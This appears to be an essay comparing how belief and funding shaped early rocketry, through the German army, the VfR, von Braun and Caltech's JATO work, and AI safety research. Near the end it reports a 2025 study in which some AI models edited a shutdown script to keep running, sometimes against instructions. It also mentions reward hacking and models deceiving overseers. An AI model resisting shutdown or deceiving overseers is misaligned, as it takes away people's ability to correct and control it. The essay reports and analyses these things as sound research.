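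Brandau points out in *Cultivating the cosmos* (2012) that enthusiasts in the German and international spaceflight movements began writing their own history in the late 1920s, while they were still looking for money. Their books set the pattern of tracing German spaceflight back to Oberth's book of 1923. Yet the inventor Hermann Ganswindt had presented a design for a reaction-driven spaceship in a Berlin concert hall in 1891, and cheap fiction had made spaceships popular in Germany before the First World War. So public interest in spaceflight existed for decades without leading to a large rocket. Anyone who credits the enthusiasts with the large rocket has to explain what was different around 1930, and the German army's interest is one obvious candidate.

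### How the German army took up rockets

Karl Becker, an artillery officer with a doctorate in engineering, started the army's programme. He had contributed to the 1926 edition of a standard textbook on ballistics, and Winter thinks he may have written its long section on rockets. That section covered a Swedish officer's solid-fuel "aerial torpedo" from the late nineteenth century, Goddard's 1919 study and Oberth's spaceships. An army expert was therefore probably studying Oberth's work before the VfR existed.

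By 1929 the newspapers were full of rocket stunts, especially the rocket cars that Max Valier and the car heir Fritz von Opel had promoted. Winter believes this publicity prompted Becker to act. Becker told a subordinate to search the literature for military uses of the liquid-fuel rocket. According to Zak, whose history of the army's Kummersdorf proving ground compares the conflicting sources, the defence minister, Wilhelm Groener, authorised research at the end of the year.

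Dornberger, an artillery captain, joined Becker's department in 1930 or 1931. Becker assigned him to turn solid-fuel rockets into a weapon that could bombard an area five or six miles away, and to develop a liquid-fuel rocket that would carry more than any artillery shell and fly farther than any gun could fire. At a meeting on 17 December 1930, Colonel Erich Karlewski approved the equivalent of $50,000 a year for the work. Winter calls Karlewski "a rocket enthusiast in the right place", so some of the enthusiasm came from inside the army.

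The two tasks give a rough idea of what the army could have done without the space movement. Armies had used solid-fuel rockets long before anyone planned a spaceship, and Dornberger completed the first task fairly easily, with the Nebelwerfer rockets that Germany fired in the Second World War. For the second task, he had almost nothing to start from. Nearly everything in print on large liquid-fuel rockets came from people who wanted to travel into space, and neither the technical colleges nor, with one exception, German industry had worked on the engines. This is the best evidence for Bainbridge's argument. The army had its own reasons to want longer-range weapons, but it took the idea of a liquid-fuel rocket from spaceflight enthusiasts.

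Lienhard goes further in *German Rocketry*, a University of Houston radio essay, but he overstates the case when he concludes that V-2s "weren't the fruit of military vision at all". Becker's order of about 1930 describes a weapon much like the V-2, and he gave it before the VfR had anything to show him. The society's first rocket exploded on 7 September 1930, and none of its rockets left the ground until May 1931. The essay also describes a 1930 photograph of Oberth and von Braun as showing "the military rocket group", but the army did not hire von Braun until two years later.

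Many histories attribute the army's interest in rockets to a loophole in the Treaty of Versailles, which restricted German guns but didn't mention rockets. Neufeld calls this a myth. Zak argues that the loophole would have made little difference, because the army could hide illegal projects for years and kept its rockets secret along with its illegal weapons. Winter still counts the loophole as a factor, though a smaller one than Germany's general wish to rearm. The treaty may also have mattered by leaving the army so short of heavy weapons that it was willing to gamble on an untried one.

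### What the army gained from the VfR

*Endlich verortet*, a German study of the Kummersdorf test stand, reports that army officers went looking for what companies and private tinkerers already knew after rockets had become part of the army's plans. The army secretly gave the VfR 5,000 marks in the spring of 1930, but soon became unhappy with how much publicity the society sought. Becker wrote an unfavourable assessment of the society's work in May 1931, just as its rockets were starting to fly.

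He turned instead to the Heylandt company near Berlin. In December 1931 the army hired Heylandt to study the best shape for a combustion chamber and nozzle, and it had the results by April 1932. The company built the army a small engine with regenerative cooling, in which fuel keeps the chamber from melting by flowing through its double wall before burning. The army could therefore learn about liquid-fuel engines without the VfR, but it still relied on the space movement, because Heylandt had gained its experience by building engines for the rocket cars of Valier, one of the best-known promoters of spaceflight in Germany.

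Dornberger also investigated other inventors. One, Wilhelm Belz, had supporters in the Nazi movement. His large rocket turned out to be a sheet-metal dummy with an ordinary powder rocket inside. Another, Albert Püllenberg, was working in Hanover with great enthusiasm but hardly any money. Dornberger told him to get an engineering degree first, and later hired him.

In the spring of 1932 Becker, Dornberger and a colleague visited the VfR's test site in civilian clothes. They wanted measurements of how an engine's thrust changed over time, how much fuel it burned per second and how hot it became. The private notes of Willy Ley, the society's vice-president, record 87 flights and more than 270 engine tests by that May, but the society didn't have the instruments to produce the figures Dornberger needed. Its pressure readings were poor, and it had no temperature readings.

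Rudolf Nebel, who ran the test site, then arranged a demonstration at Kummersdorf without telling the society's board. The army promised him about 1,360 marks if the rocket worked. *Endlich verortet* dates the launch to 22 June 1932, while other accounts give dates from May to August. Dornberger remembered the rocket climbing a little over 100 feet before it swerved and crashed in a wood. Zak gives the height as about 600 metres, and suspects that the army called the launch a failure to avoid funding the society. Becker was still willing to support the work if the members did it in secret on army land, but Nebel refused.

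Von Braun, then twenty, went to see Becker and came away convinced that the army was the only way forward. Dornberger had noticed his energy and "astonishing theoretical knowledge", and the army offered von Braun a research grant and the chance to earn a doctorate in physics. He started at Kummersdorf in October or November 1932 with a team of one mechanic, Heinrich Grünow, who also came from the VfR.

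The army therefore got almost no usable test results from the VfR. It got some designs, though these are hard to separate from what it could learn elsewhere. Von Braun's first army engine was water-cooled, like the VfR's rocket at Kummersdorf, and in January 1933 it produced 140 kilograms of thrust for a minute. His next engines used their own fuel for cooling. The VfR was testing the same method that spring, but Heylandt had already used it.

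The most important thing the army gained from the enthusiasts was people, but very few joined in the first few years. Winter names only von Braun and Grünow before 1937, by which time the army employed at least 90 people on rockets. Klaus Riedel, Kurt Heinisch, Helmut Zoike and Hans Hüter of the VfR spent the intervening years at the electrical company Siemens and joined when the programme moved to Peenemünde. Members of other German space societies came too. Oberth arrived when the V-2 was practically finished. Meanwhile the army had hired Walter Riedel and Arthur Rudolph, both from Heylandt, and Walter Thiel, a propulsion expert who worked on the V-2's engine. That engine produced 25 tonnes of thrust, well over a hundred times as much as the largest one the VfR ever fired.

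Most of what the VfR gave the army thus depended on von Braun, and the army did not depend on the society as a whole. If he had refused the job in 1932, the army would still have had its orders, its money and the Heylandt engineers, but nobody can say whether it would have built a V-2 by 1942, when the first one flew successfully.

### Whether von Braun steered the army

Von Braun wrote after the war that the army's "funds and facilities" had seemed "the only practical approach to space travel", but by then he had good reason to present his weapons work as a step towards the Moon. His arrest during the war is better evidence, because the Gestapo had no interest in improving his reputation with Americans. They arrested him and three others in March 1944, apparently because the men had said at a party that Germany would probably lose and that their main task was to build a spaceship. A reviewer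 of Neufeld's biography in The New York Review of Books accepts that interplanetary travel was von Braun's main purpose from the age of eighteen until he died.

His motive explains why he took the job, but it does not explain why the army offered it or show that he changed what the army built. Officers with no interest in space had asked for a long-range rocket before they met him. Dornberger later recalled that they had cared little about a trajectory to Venus or the air supply in a ship bound for Mars, although he too came to believe in spaceflight after the V-2 flew.

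Becker wanted a weapon that would outrange artillery, so the army had a military reason to start the rocket programme, even though the V-2 arguably served the space enthusiasts better. The V-2 killed about 5,000 people on the Allied side and, in Neufeld's view, had only a minor effect on the war. He calls it "an extraordinarily expensive way to drop a one-ton bomb" and thinks Germany should have spent the money on aircraft. This poor result could suggest that the enthusiasts had talked the army into it, but the programme's leaders did not know in 1930 that the weapon would be inaccurate and ruinously expensive. Neufeld's article on the V-2's place among Germany's wartime priorities reports that Hitler himself called the missile revolutionary in August 1941. Von Braun and Dornberger were in the room, so the enthusiasts may have helped keep the money coming even though they had not started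 the programme.

"Military detour" also makes the movement sound more united than it was. Nebel had written to the army about long-range artillery, but would not give up his independence to work on it. After the VfR collapsed, Ley moved its members into another society. In 1934 the founder of the British Interplanetary Society wrote to an American colleague that the German government had offered this society a good deal of money if it kept its results secret. The founder had heard from a German member that the society refused because it knew the government wanted a weapon. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that particular people chose the detour. By then they had few other choices, because the regime had banned private rocket experiments.

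### Comparing the countries

Germany had both organised enthusiasts and an army that wanted a long-range rocket, while for a long time the United States had only the enthusiasts. Goddard demonstrated a military rocket to American officers just before the First World War ended, but nothing large came of it. According to Malina, a member of the GALCIT group, a senior officer of the Army Ordnance Division visited the group in October 1938 and told its members that, in the army's experience, rockets had little military use. Malina and his friends had been working largely at their own expense, while Germany had been developing liquid-fuel rockets with public money for about eight years.

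The contrast suggests that enthusiasts could not build a large rocket without a rich sponsor. But part of the American army was interested in rockets, even though another branch had turned them down. The same year, an aircraft company asked the GALCIT group whether rockets could help heavy planes take off, and in 1939 the group became a project of the Army Air Corps, which wanted rockets for the same purpose (jet-assisted take-off, or JATO). This was an ordinary military use, and it required small engines rather than missiles. Geography may explain part of the difference between the two countries, since the United States had no likely enemy within 320 kilometres and Germany had several.

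Britain had enthusiasts from 1933 but no large rocket. The law kept them from experimenting, so the British case is weak evidence of what they could have achieved with or without an army.

The Soviet Union had both enthusiasts and a military sponsor, but it had nothing like the V-2 in 1945, so these were evidently not enough. Winter finds the link between amateur societies and the space programme even stronger there than in Germany, because Korolev and other leading designers first learned about rockets by running the amateur groups. The state also supported them, and in 1933 it merged the Moscow group with a military laboratory to form a single rocket institute. Soviet engineers were flying liquid-fuel research rockets by 1936. But in Stalin's purges of the late 1930s, the police shot the institute's director and sent Korolev to a labour camp. Germany's programme, by contrast, had a stable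 leadership and years of growing budgets.

A direct test of Bainbridge's counterfactual would require a country whose army wanted a long-range liquid-fuel rocket but had no space enthusiasts to learn from, and none of these countries fits that description. There may be no such case because armies got the idea only from enthusiasts, as Bainbridge would expect, or simply because enthusiasts had spread to every country with the industry to build rockets.

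The countries were not independent of one another either. Siddiqi shows that the early groups followed each other's work closely. Goddard wrote to the Moscow society in August 1924, and one of its leaders read the letter to an audience. Nikolai Rynin asked Goddard for a copy of his 1919 study in 1926 and later published parts of it in Russian. An officer of the American Interplanetary Society visited the VfR's test site in April 1931. Much of what the Soviet enthusiasts knew came from the United States and Germany, and German officers had read Goddard, so the countries can't be compared as separate trials. The movement's international reach therefore supports Bainbridge's second stage but weakens the comparison that might have confirmed the rest of his theory.

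After 1944 it was clear that a large rocket worked, so governments didn't have to believe in space travel to want one as a missile. The National Museum of the United States Army's *Early Army Space Innovation* describes how Army Ordnance, which had seen little use for rockets in 1938, ordered more than 100 V-2s shipped to America, along with trainloads of parts and hundreds of German personnel. The Soviet Union and France also brought in German engineers.

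Neufeld estimates that the V-2 brought forward the intercontinental missile and the space launcher by as much as a decade, and he notes that American and Soviet groups were working on rockets before the Germans arrived. On that estimate, the German enthusiasts, through the V-2, brought these rockets forward by at most ten years, and possibly much less, depending on what the army would have managed without von Braun. The question is therefore how much earlier the large rocket came because of the enthusiasts, since few people would now claim that nobody would ever have built it without them.

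### Bainbridge's concession and his hopes for a new movement

By 2002 Bainbridge had partly conceded. He replied that Neufeld and McDougall were writing about later phases and that the movement was "certainly" crucial at the very beginning, but he allowed that there was "room to debate how long it was influential and when institutional factors took control". This makes the two accounts largely compatible. Enthusiasts supplied the idea and the first engineers, and governments supplied the scale. The reply works better against McDougall than against Neufeld. The German army began paying for rockets less than three years after the VfR's founding, so in Germany the third and fourth stages of the theory overlapped almost from the start.

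Bainbridge cared about the history mainly for what it implied about the future of spaceflight, which he thought could not develop fully without the "often irrational impetus" of a social movement. Satellites near the Earth pay for themselves, but he saw no profit in going much beyond them. He did not expect public opinion to help either. In the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of Americans, the share who wanted more money for the space programme rose from 7.8% in 1973 to 10.8% in 1998. He calculated that at that rate supporters would become a majority in about 2325.

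He himself called the projection scientifically indefensible, because support rises and falls with events. In 1988, after the Space Shuttle returned to flight following the Challenger disaster, support for more spending had reached 18.9%, and the share of Americans who wanted less had dropped from 61.4% to 42.2%. Launius's more recent figure of roughly 30% in favour of more spending would mean much faster growth, if the polls are comparable.

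The later space movement also gives Bainbridge's theory little support. By the mid-1980s the United States had nearly 50 space interest groups, with more than 300,000 members in total. Michaud concludes that pro-space groups had played no significant part in most major decisions on space policy since 1972. The exception was the defeat of a treaty on the Moon, where they had more powerful allies. The VfR had fewer than 300 members in 1932, the year the army hired von Braun. It mattered because it included some of the few people in Germany who had fired a liquid-fuel engine, and the army was looking for such people. NASA and its contractors, by contrast, already had thousands of engineers.

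Bainbridge proposed a new and more radical movement, which he called Starbase. People would record their personalities in a database, and future technology would bring them back to life in bodies suited to other worlds. He had already written software with 15,600 questions to record them. A law would forbid resurrection on Earth, and only people who had contributed to interstellar civilisation would earn the right to be resurrected in space. He thought the promise of eternal life would motivate people to pay for spaceflight, which profit and science had failed to do.

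The plan strongly resembles Fedorov's common task, but with computers in place of scattered particles. It also shows that Bainbridge belonged to the kind of movement he studied. Someone who hopes that a movement will take humanity to the stars has a reason to conclude that a movement got it into space. Winter supports his claim about the origin of the idea by showing how little the German army knew about liquid-fuel rockets apart from the enthusiasts' work. There is no comparable support for his larger claim that ordinary motives could not have produced the large rocket at about the same time.

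## How belief and funding chose the research problems

The enthusiasts hoped to reach space, so they were working on liquid-fuel engines before the German army wanted one. Reaching space takes far more speed than hitting a target a few miles away, and the powder rockets of the day could not come close to that speed. Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper contained the equation that relates the speed a rocket can reach to the fuel it carries.

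### Why a space rocket needs a fast exhaust

A rocket moves forward by throwing gas backward. Each kilogram of gas adds a little speed, and it adds more as the rocket gets lighter. Adding up these small gains, and ignoring gravity and air resistance, gives the rocket equation:

Δv = v_e ln(m0/m1)

Here Δv ("delta-v") is the total speed the rocket can gain, v_e is the exhaust velocity (the speed at which gas leaves the engine), and ln is the natural logarithm. The rocket's mass is m0 at launch and m1 once it has burned all its propellant (the fuel plus whatever supplies the oxygen). Rearranging the equation gives the ratio of full to empty mass, m0/m1 = e^(Δv/v_e), where e is about 2.718. Because the exhaust velocity is in the exponent, a modest increase in it greatly reduces the propellant needed.

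Reaching orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 km/s. Roughly 7.8 km/s of this is orbital speed, and gravity and air resistance account for the rest. With an exhaust velocity of 3 km/s, the exponent is 9.4/3, or about 3.13, and the mass ratio is about 23. A 100-tonne rocket would have a little over 4 tonnes left for its engine, tanks and cargo. At 2 km/s the ratio is about 110, which leaves 0.9 tonnes, and nobody could build the engine and tanks of a 100-tonne rocket that light. Dropping empty tanks on the way up helps. If two stages each supply half the Δv, each needs a ratio of 4.8 at 3 km/s or 10.5 at 2 km/s, so the faster exhaust still matters a great deal.

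Exhaust velocity hardly matters for artillery. The German army's first rocket task was to bombard an area five or six miles away, which requires a speed of about 0.3 km/s, ignoring air resistance. Even with an exhaust velocity of only 1 km/s, propellant would make up about a quarter of the launch weight. Anyone aiming at space therefore had a reason to pursue energetic liquid propellants, which ordinary artillery did not need. The V-2 fell in between, since its 320-kilometre range requires about 1.8 km/s. That means a mass ratio of about 6 with a 1 km/s exhaust, or about 2.5 with a 2 km/s exhaust. So once the army wanted to outrange its guns, it had its own reason to prefer liquids, though a weaker one than the enthusiasts had.

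### The GALCIT group's first programme

Frank Malina became interested in space at twelve, when he read Jules Verne in Czech. By 1935 he was a graduate assistant in Caltech's aeronautical laboratory, where a fellow student, William Bollay, gave a lecture on rocket-powered aircraft. Newspaper reports of the lecture brought Jack Parsons and Ed Forman to Caltech. They wanted to build a liquid-propellant motor but lacked the money and training to do it.

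The three men read what Tsiolkovsky, Goddard, Oberth and the French pioneer Robert Esnault-Pelterie had published. Malina (1986), in *The Rocket Pioneers*, recalled that scientists generally regarded this literature as science fiction, because the engines anyone had tested fell so far short of what spaceflight required. Like Goddard before them, the group chose an easier goal, a sounding rocket, which carries instruments higher than a balloon can go and then falls back. A sounding rocket doesn't have to reach orbital speed. To coast up to 70 kilometres, for example, it needs only about 1.2 km/s, again ignoring air resistance.

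The group concluded that, even for this, nobody knew enough to design an engine that would meet a specified performance. After much argument, they decided not to work on the rocket's shell, stabiliser, launching method or parachute until someone had an engine with a reasonable specific impulse. Specific impulse measures how much push an engine gets from each kilogram of propellant. It rises in proportion to the exhaust velocity, so they had in effect chosen v_e as the term to work on first. Their programme consisted of theoretical studies of the engine's thermodynamics and of how a sounding rocket would fly, along with simple ground tests of liquid and solid motors.

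Parsons and Forman wanted at least to launch some models. They kept firing small black-powder rockets for the next three years, while the group worked mainly on the ground. By January 1937 the group's alcohol-and-oxygen motor had run for 44 seconds. In March Malina and another student, Apollo Smith, finished calculating how high a sounding rocket could climb. Von Kármán, the laboratory's director, found the results good enough to continue his support.

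The group studied rockets because its members wanted to reach space, but Malina credits the order of their work to von Kármán, who taught them to understand the physics before starting on expensive trial and error. Parsons and Forman were at least as enthusiastic as Malina, and might well have spent those years launching models if left to themselves. Malina thought their impatience was typical of pioneers, who have to demonstrate their dreams to win support before the technology is ready. When the demonstrations failed, support became even harder to get.

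### Oberth's rocket for a film premiere

In Berlin, the director Fritz Lang hired Hermann Oberth as an adviser on *Frau im Mond* (Woman in the Moon), a film about a lunar voyage, and asked him to build a real rocket to launch at the premiere. The film opened on 15 October 1929 and was a great success, but Oberth had no rocket to launch, according to Linda Hall Library's *Hermann Oberth*.

The film company, Ufa, wanted a rocket nearly 14 metres long. Rudolf Nebel, then Oberth's assistant, proposed a much smaller one, and they compromised on about two metres. Oberth had roughly three months and no proven engine. As the date approached, he replaced his original design with a cruder one that would burn sticks of carbon in liquid oxygen, but he never found a suitable form of carbon. Because Ufa was paying for a spectacle by a fixed date, Oberth had to attempt the whole rocket at once, which the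 GALCIT group later refused to do.

The VfR inherited the tools and a launching stand, so the money was not entirely wasted. Oberth and several members then reworked a small cone-shaped motor he had designed, and on 23 July 1930 a state institute certified that it had produced about 7 kilograms of thrust for 90 seconds on 7 kilograms of propellant. Those figures imply an exhaust velocity of about 0.9 km/s, less than a third of the 3 km/s in the orbital example. But the VfR now had a measured result to improve on with its next engine.

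The comparison makes the GALCIT group look somewhat better than it should. Its members started six years later, could copy a motor design from the American Rocket Society, and worked at one of the world's leading aeronautical laboratories. They also had no sponsor at first, so nobody could set them a deadline.

### From the sounding rocket to JATO

The group's first practical enquiry came in August 1938, when the Consolidated Aircraft Company asked about using rockets to help aeroplanes take off. Malina reported that the rocket engine suited the job particularly well. That December General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Corps, asked a committee of the National Academy of Sciences to work on several problems, including rockets for boosting aeroplanes. Von Kármán, who already had a rocket group at Caltech, chose the rocket problem from Arnold's list, according to Engineering and Science's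 *Research and Development at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, GALCIT* (1946). The Massachusetts Institute of Technology took on windscreen icing.

The JATO (jet-assisted take-off) contract that followed in 1939 was for engines that would shorten an aircraft's take-off or briefly help it climb or fly faster. The Air Corps avoided the word "rocket", and the group did the same. The engines had to push steadily for ten to thirty seconds, but almost nobody had run a powder rocket for longer than one second.

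Engineering and Science describes two ways of getting a longer push from solid fuel. One was to fire a row of fast-burning charges in succession, but earlier experimenters had found the timing unreliable, and the jerks were hard on pilot and plane. The other was to make a charge that burned only at one end, like a cigarette. The group chose the second, and most of its early charges exploded. Some people suspected that this kind of burning was inherently unstable, but in 1940 von Kármán and Malina derived equations showing that it could be steady. If the pressure in the chamber rises a little, gas escapes through the nozzle faster than the burning surface produces it, and the pressure falls back. The explosions therefore had to have mechanical causes, such as cracks in the charge or flame creeping down its sides, and the group looked for those.

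By the summer of 1941, after many hundreds of tests, the project had a small motor that produced up to 28 pounds of thrust for 12 seconds. Workers pressed its two pounds of powder into the chamber in 22 layers, each under 18 tons of pressure. In August, a test pilot, Captain Homer Boushey, flew an Ercoupe light aeroplane with six of these motors under its wings.

The motor's figures show how far the work had moved from space travel. Multiplying thrust by burn time and dividing by the mass of powder gives an exhaust velocity of at most about 1.65 km/s. With that exhaust velocity, a single-stage rocket would need a mass ratio of about 300 to reach orbit. But the motor was adequate for giving an aeroplane a short push along a runway, and the sponsor cared much more about reliability than exhaust velocity.

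Reliability came to depend on storage. The Ercoupe's motors worked when a few days old, but most of the motors that the group exposed to changing temperatures later exploded. The Navy wanted JATO for aircraft carriers and needed charges that would survive anywhere from Alaska to Africa. Parsons solved this problem in 1942 with a mixture of asphalt and potassium perchlorate. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Early U.S. Rocketry*, asphalt flexed instead of cracking as the earlier fuels had. In 1943 the Navy began placing large orders for motors with 200 pounds of thrust, and later for motors with 500 and 1,000.

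Storage also determined the choice of liquid propellants, because the Air Corps wanted ones that could be kept in the tank. Goddard and the VfR used liquid oxygen because it gives a fast exhaust, but it boils away and is awkward to keep at an airfield. The group narrowed the possible oxidisers to four and then chose red fuming nitric acid, which is nitric acid with nitrogen dioxide dissolved in it. From July 1940 the group worked towards a unit that would deliver 1,000 pounds of thrust for about a minute.

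Engines burning nitric acid and petrol ignited badly and throbbed until they stopped or blew up, and nobody at Caltech knew why. A chemist working for Robert Truax, who ran the Navy's rocket research, suggested aniline, a liquid that catches fire on contact with the acid. With aniline the flame was steady, and the engine no longer needed an ignition system. In 1942 the Caltech group fitted two engines, each with 1,000 pounds of thrust, to an A-20A bomber and fired them 44 times in succession without a failure.

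The sponsor's needs are enough to explain this choice of propellants, since German engineers with similar needs made a similar choice. SMECC's *Heinz Muller Bmw and Bell Aerospace* explains that anti-aircraft crews could not stop to load liquid oxygen once bombers were on the way, so Germany also developed storable propellants. But the GALCIT group at Caltech was already considering storable propellants before the Air Corps paid for the work. The group had tried nitrogen dioxide as an oxidiser in one of its unpaid experiments, and Parsons had suggested storable oxidisers in a report of June 1937. The army's money made storable propellants the group's main line of research, when they had been one of several.

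JATO mattered less to the war on land than the Air Corps had expected, partly because bulldozers made it easy to build longer runways.

### What JATO contributed to spaceflight

The Apollo service module and lunar module used propellants of the type the group had developed. They burned a fuel based on hydrazine with an oxidiser based on nitrogen dioxide, a combination the group had listed in its patent alongside nitric acid and aniline. The Air Corps had asked for liquids that keep well and ignite on contact, for use at airfields. Their exhaust is slower than that of hydrogen and oxygen, but they are well suited to a spacecraft engine, which may have to start after days in space with nobody there to repair it.

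Later solid fuels also built on Parsons's. In 1945 Charles Bartley at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory replaced the asphalt with a synthetic rubber, and the Space Shuttle's boosters later burned a rubbery fuel with a perchlorate. The rocket equation includes a fuel's exhaust speed but not whether the fuel is solid or liquid, so it ruled out the weak solid fuels of the 1920s, at least for reaching orbit, but not solid fuels in general.

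The group also returned to its sounding rocket. In 1944 the army's Ordnance Department asked Caltech for long-range missiles, and von Kármán proposed one called the Corporal. Malina argued that the laboratory should first build a smaller liquid-fuel rocket. This rocket, the WAC Corporal, burned nitric acid and aniline and climbed 44 miles (71 kilometres) in October 1945, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. It served the army as a trial for the missile, and it was also the instrument-carrying rocket that Malina had wanted to build in 1936.

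This is better evidence that belief influenced the work than anything in the JATO contract. A contractor with no interest in space could have made the same argument for an intermediate step, but Malina had wanted to build this rocket for nine years. He had waited through six years of work on aircraft, and the group might never have built the rocket without the army's money.

### How predictions about AI became research topics

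AI researchers have no equivalent of the rocket equation. Nobody can calculate which technical problem to solve first in order to control a machine more intelligent than its makers. The connection between belief and research topic is therefore looser and harder to document than in rocketry.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their account, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, turned the philosophers' fears into a technical programme with five problems:

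- *negative side effects*, or damage a system does while pursuing its goal;
- *reward hacking*, which is scoring well without doing what the designers intended;
- *scalable oversight*, or supervising work that people can't easily check;
- *safe exploration*, which means learning by trial and error without dangerous trials;
- *robustness to distributional shift*, or staying reliable when conditions differ from those in training.

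Roytburg and Miller match three of these problems to predictions. They link side effects to Bostrom's story of a machine that makes paperclips at everyone's expense, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of machines that deceive people to reach their goals, and scalable oversight to the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence.

A resemblance between two ideas does not show that one came from the other, as the case of Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky illustrates. For reward hacking, Roytburg and Miller cite a book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2025, nine years after the paper that listed the problem. Yudkowsky had expressed similar fears much earlier, so the influence is quite possible, but that citation does not establish it. The 2016 paper describes its subject as harm from the "poor design of real-world AI systems". Such harm does not require superintelligence, since even a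 cleaning robot can cause unwanted side effects by knocking over vases.

Some topics clearly came from the predictions. Theorists studied corrigibility (whether a machine would let people correct it or switch it off), machines that rewrite their own code, and "wireheading", in which a machine seizes control of its own reward signal. When they began, no product was capable enough to need such work. Other topics would exist even if nobody had imagined a superintelligence. Companies would still want image classifiers that cope with blurred pictures and wrongly labelled training data, and a way to delete a person's data from a trained model.

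Several of the most important AI safety topics grew out of both belief and funding. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers is one response to the fear that nobody can write down human values exactly. It also makes a chatbot follow instructions, which customers pay for. Interpretability, the study of how a model turns inputs into outputs, could expose a model that was deceiving its overseers, and it could also help explain why a bank's software turned down a loan. As with the liquid-fuel rocket, a believer and a sponsor can want the same technology for different reasons, so it is hard to tell from the research alone which of them was responsible for it.

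### What surveys of the research found

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh asked whether AI safety is mainly about existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms for AI with "safe", "robust" or "align" and their variants. The search found 2,666 papers, and they added 117 more by following the references of 11 influential works. They then removed papers that did not focus on AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

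They sorted these papers by the risks they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. Then came lack of monitoring (which includes interpretability), badly specified systems, lack of control over what a system does, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model) and changing conditions. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", was the closest to the early predictions. It contained the work on corrigibility, wireheading and self-modification, and the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

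This result is partly due to the search method. "Robust" is an everyday word in statistics, so the search was bound to find many papers about noisy data. Peer-reviewed databases also leave out much of what the believers wrote, because they published it on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, whose search ended on 1 November 2023, acknowledge this gap. Their review is convincing evidence that a great deal of safety research has nothing to do with superintelligence, but we cannot infer from it how much research the fear of superintelligence has prompted.

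Roytburg and Miller studied how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. AI ethics here means research on present harms such as bias and unfair decisions. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and filtered them, first with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then with a language model. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 used only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 a mixture. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category, significantly more than in networks with randomly shuffled labels.

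The two fields are less separate than this figure suggests. By the same scoring, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51%, had used keywords from both. Most of the concentration that Roytburg and Miller stress comes from the shape of the network, since the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, and still on 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled. Their clearest evidence of distance is that only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with an expected 21.5%.

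Roytburg and Miller point out that interpretability research in AI safety and transparency research in AI ethics both deal with models that nobody can see inside. The two communities had different convictions but arrived at closely related problems, and they still worked largely apart. Critics of longtermism argue that a focus on speculative dangers draws money and talent away from people whom AI is already harming. These conferences had almost as many papers on one field as on the other, so safety had not crowded out ethics, though we can't tell from the counts how much ethics research there would have been without safety research.

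None of these counts shows who chose the topics. For JATO, historians can read the contract to see what the Air Corps asked for. AI papers often name a funder in their acknowledgements, which *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) used to trace company money. It states that commercial motives often lead companies to favour profitable topics, which is plausible, but the study itself measured citations. Testing the claim for AI safety would require comparing the topics of company-funded papers with those of papers funded by foundations and governments.

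### How the field defines itself

The surveys disagree about the size of AI safety partly because they define the field differently. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh required a safety motive, while Roytburg and Miller relied on vocabulary. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew on safety-related papers from 35 laboratories, including Google Research, Meta and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The results also depend on which conferences a survey covers. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which studied what counts as safety, used 69,290 papers with usable abstracts, 76.5% from machine-learning conferences and only 2.5% from conferences on ethics and society.

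*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes three definitions of the field. The Safety Conception includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field mainly to disasters from future systems. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, so work counts if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. This definition would exclude much of Bostrom's theoretical work.

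Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many researchers would accept the first definition if asked, but often act on the second. The AI Alignment Forum, for instance, says it exists mainly because powerful AI with the wrong goals may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. Researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI emphasised "long-term and long-tail risks" in an influential agenda. These examples don't show how common the habit is.

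The definition affects what researchers read, whom they work with, which projects get priority and whom governments consult as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore recommend the Safety Conception, under which people would judge every project by how much harm it could prevent instead of drawing arbitrary lines. But the line around catastrophe is arbitrary only if catastrophe is unlikely or needs no special research, so the dispute over the definition is largely about whether to expect catastrophe. Someone who expects advanced AI to threaten human survival has a reason to treat that danger separately, just as someone who wanted to reach orbit had a reason to treat exhaust velocity separately.

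### Early worries that researchers can now test

For years, researchers could do little but theorize about the most speculative topics, because no machine existed to experiment on. Scalable oversight was among the first of these topics they could test. In a method called "sandwiching", researchers choose a task that a model does better than its supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good work out of the model, and the expert then judges the result. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that researchers hope a technique that passes this test will also work where no human expert exists. That remains an assumption, much as a successful motor test on a stand could not prove that a rocket would fly.

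Corrigibility became testable as well. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some of OpenAI's models sometimes altered the shutdown script to keep running, in a few runs even after being told to allow the shutdown. Early theorists had argued that a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off, since it could not reach the goal afterwards. That may be why the models altered the script, or their training may have taught them to get round any obstacle, including shutdown. Researchers can now test which explanation fits better by varying the instructions and the obstacle.

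## How believers were recruited, funded and kept

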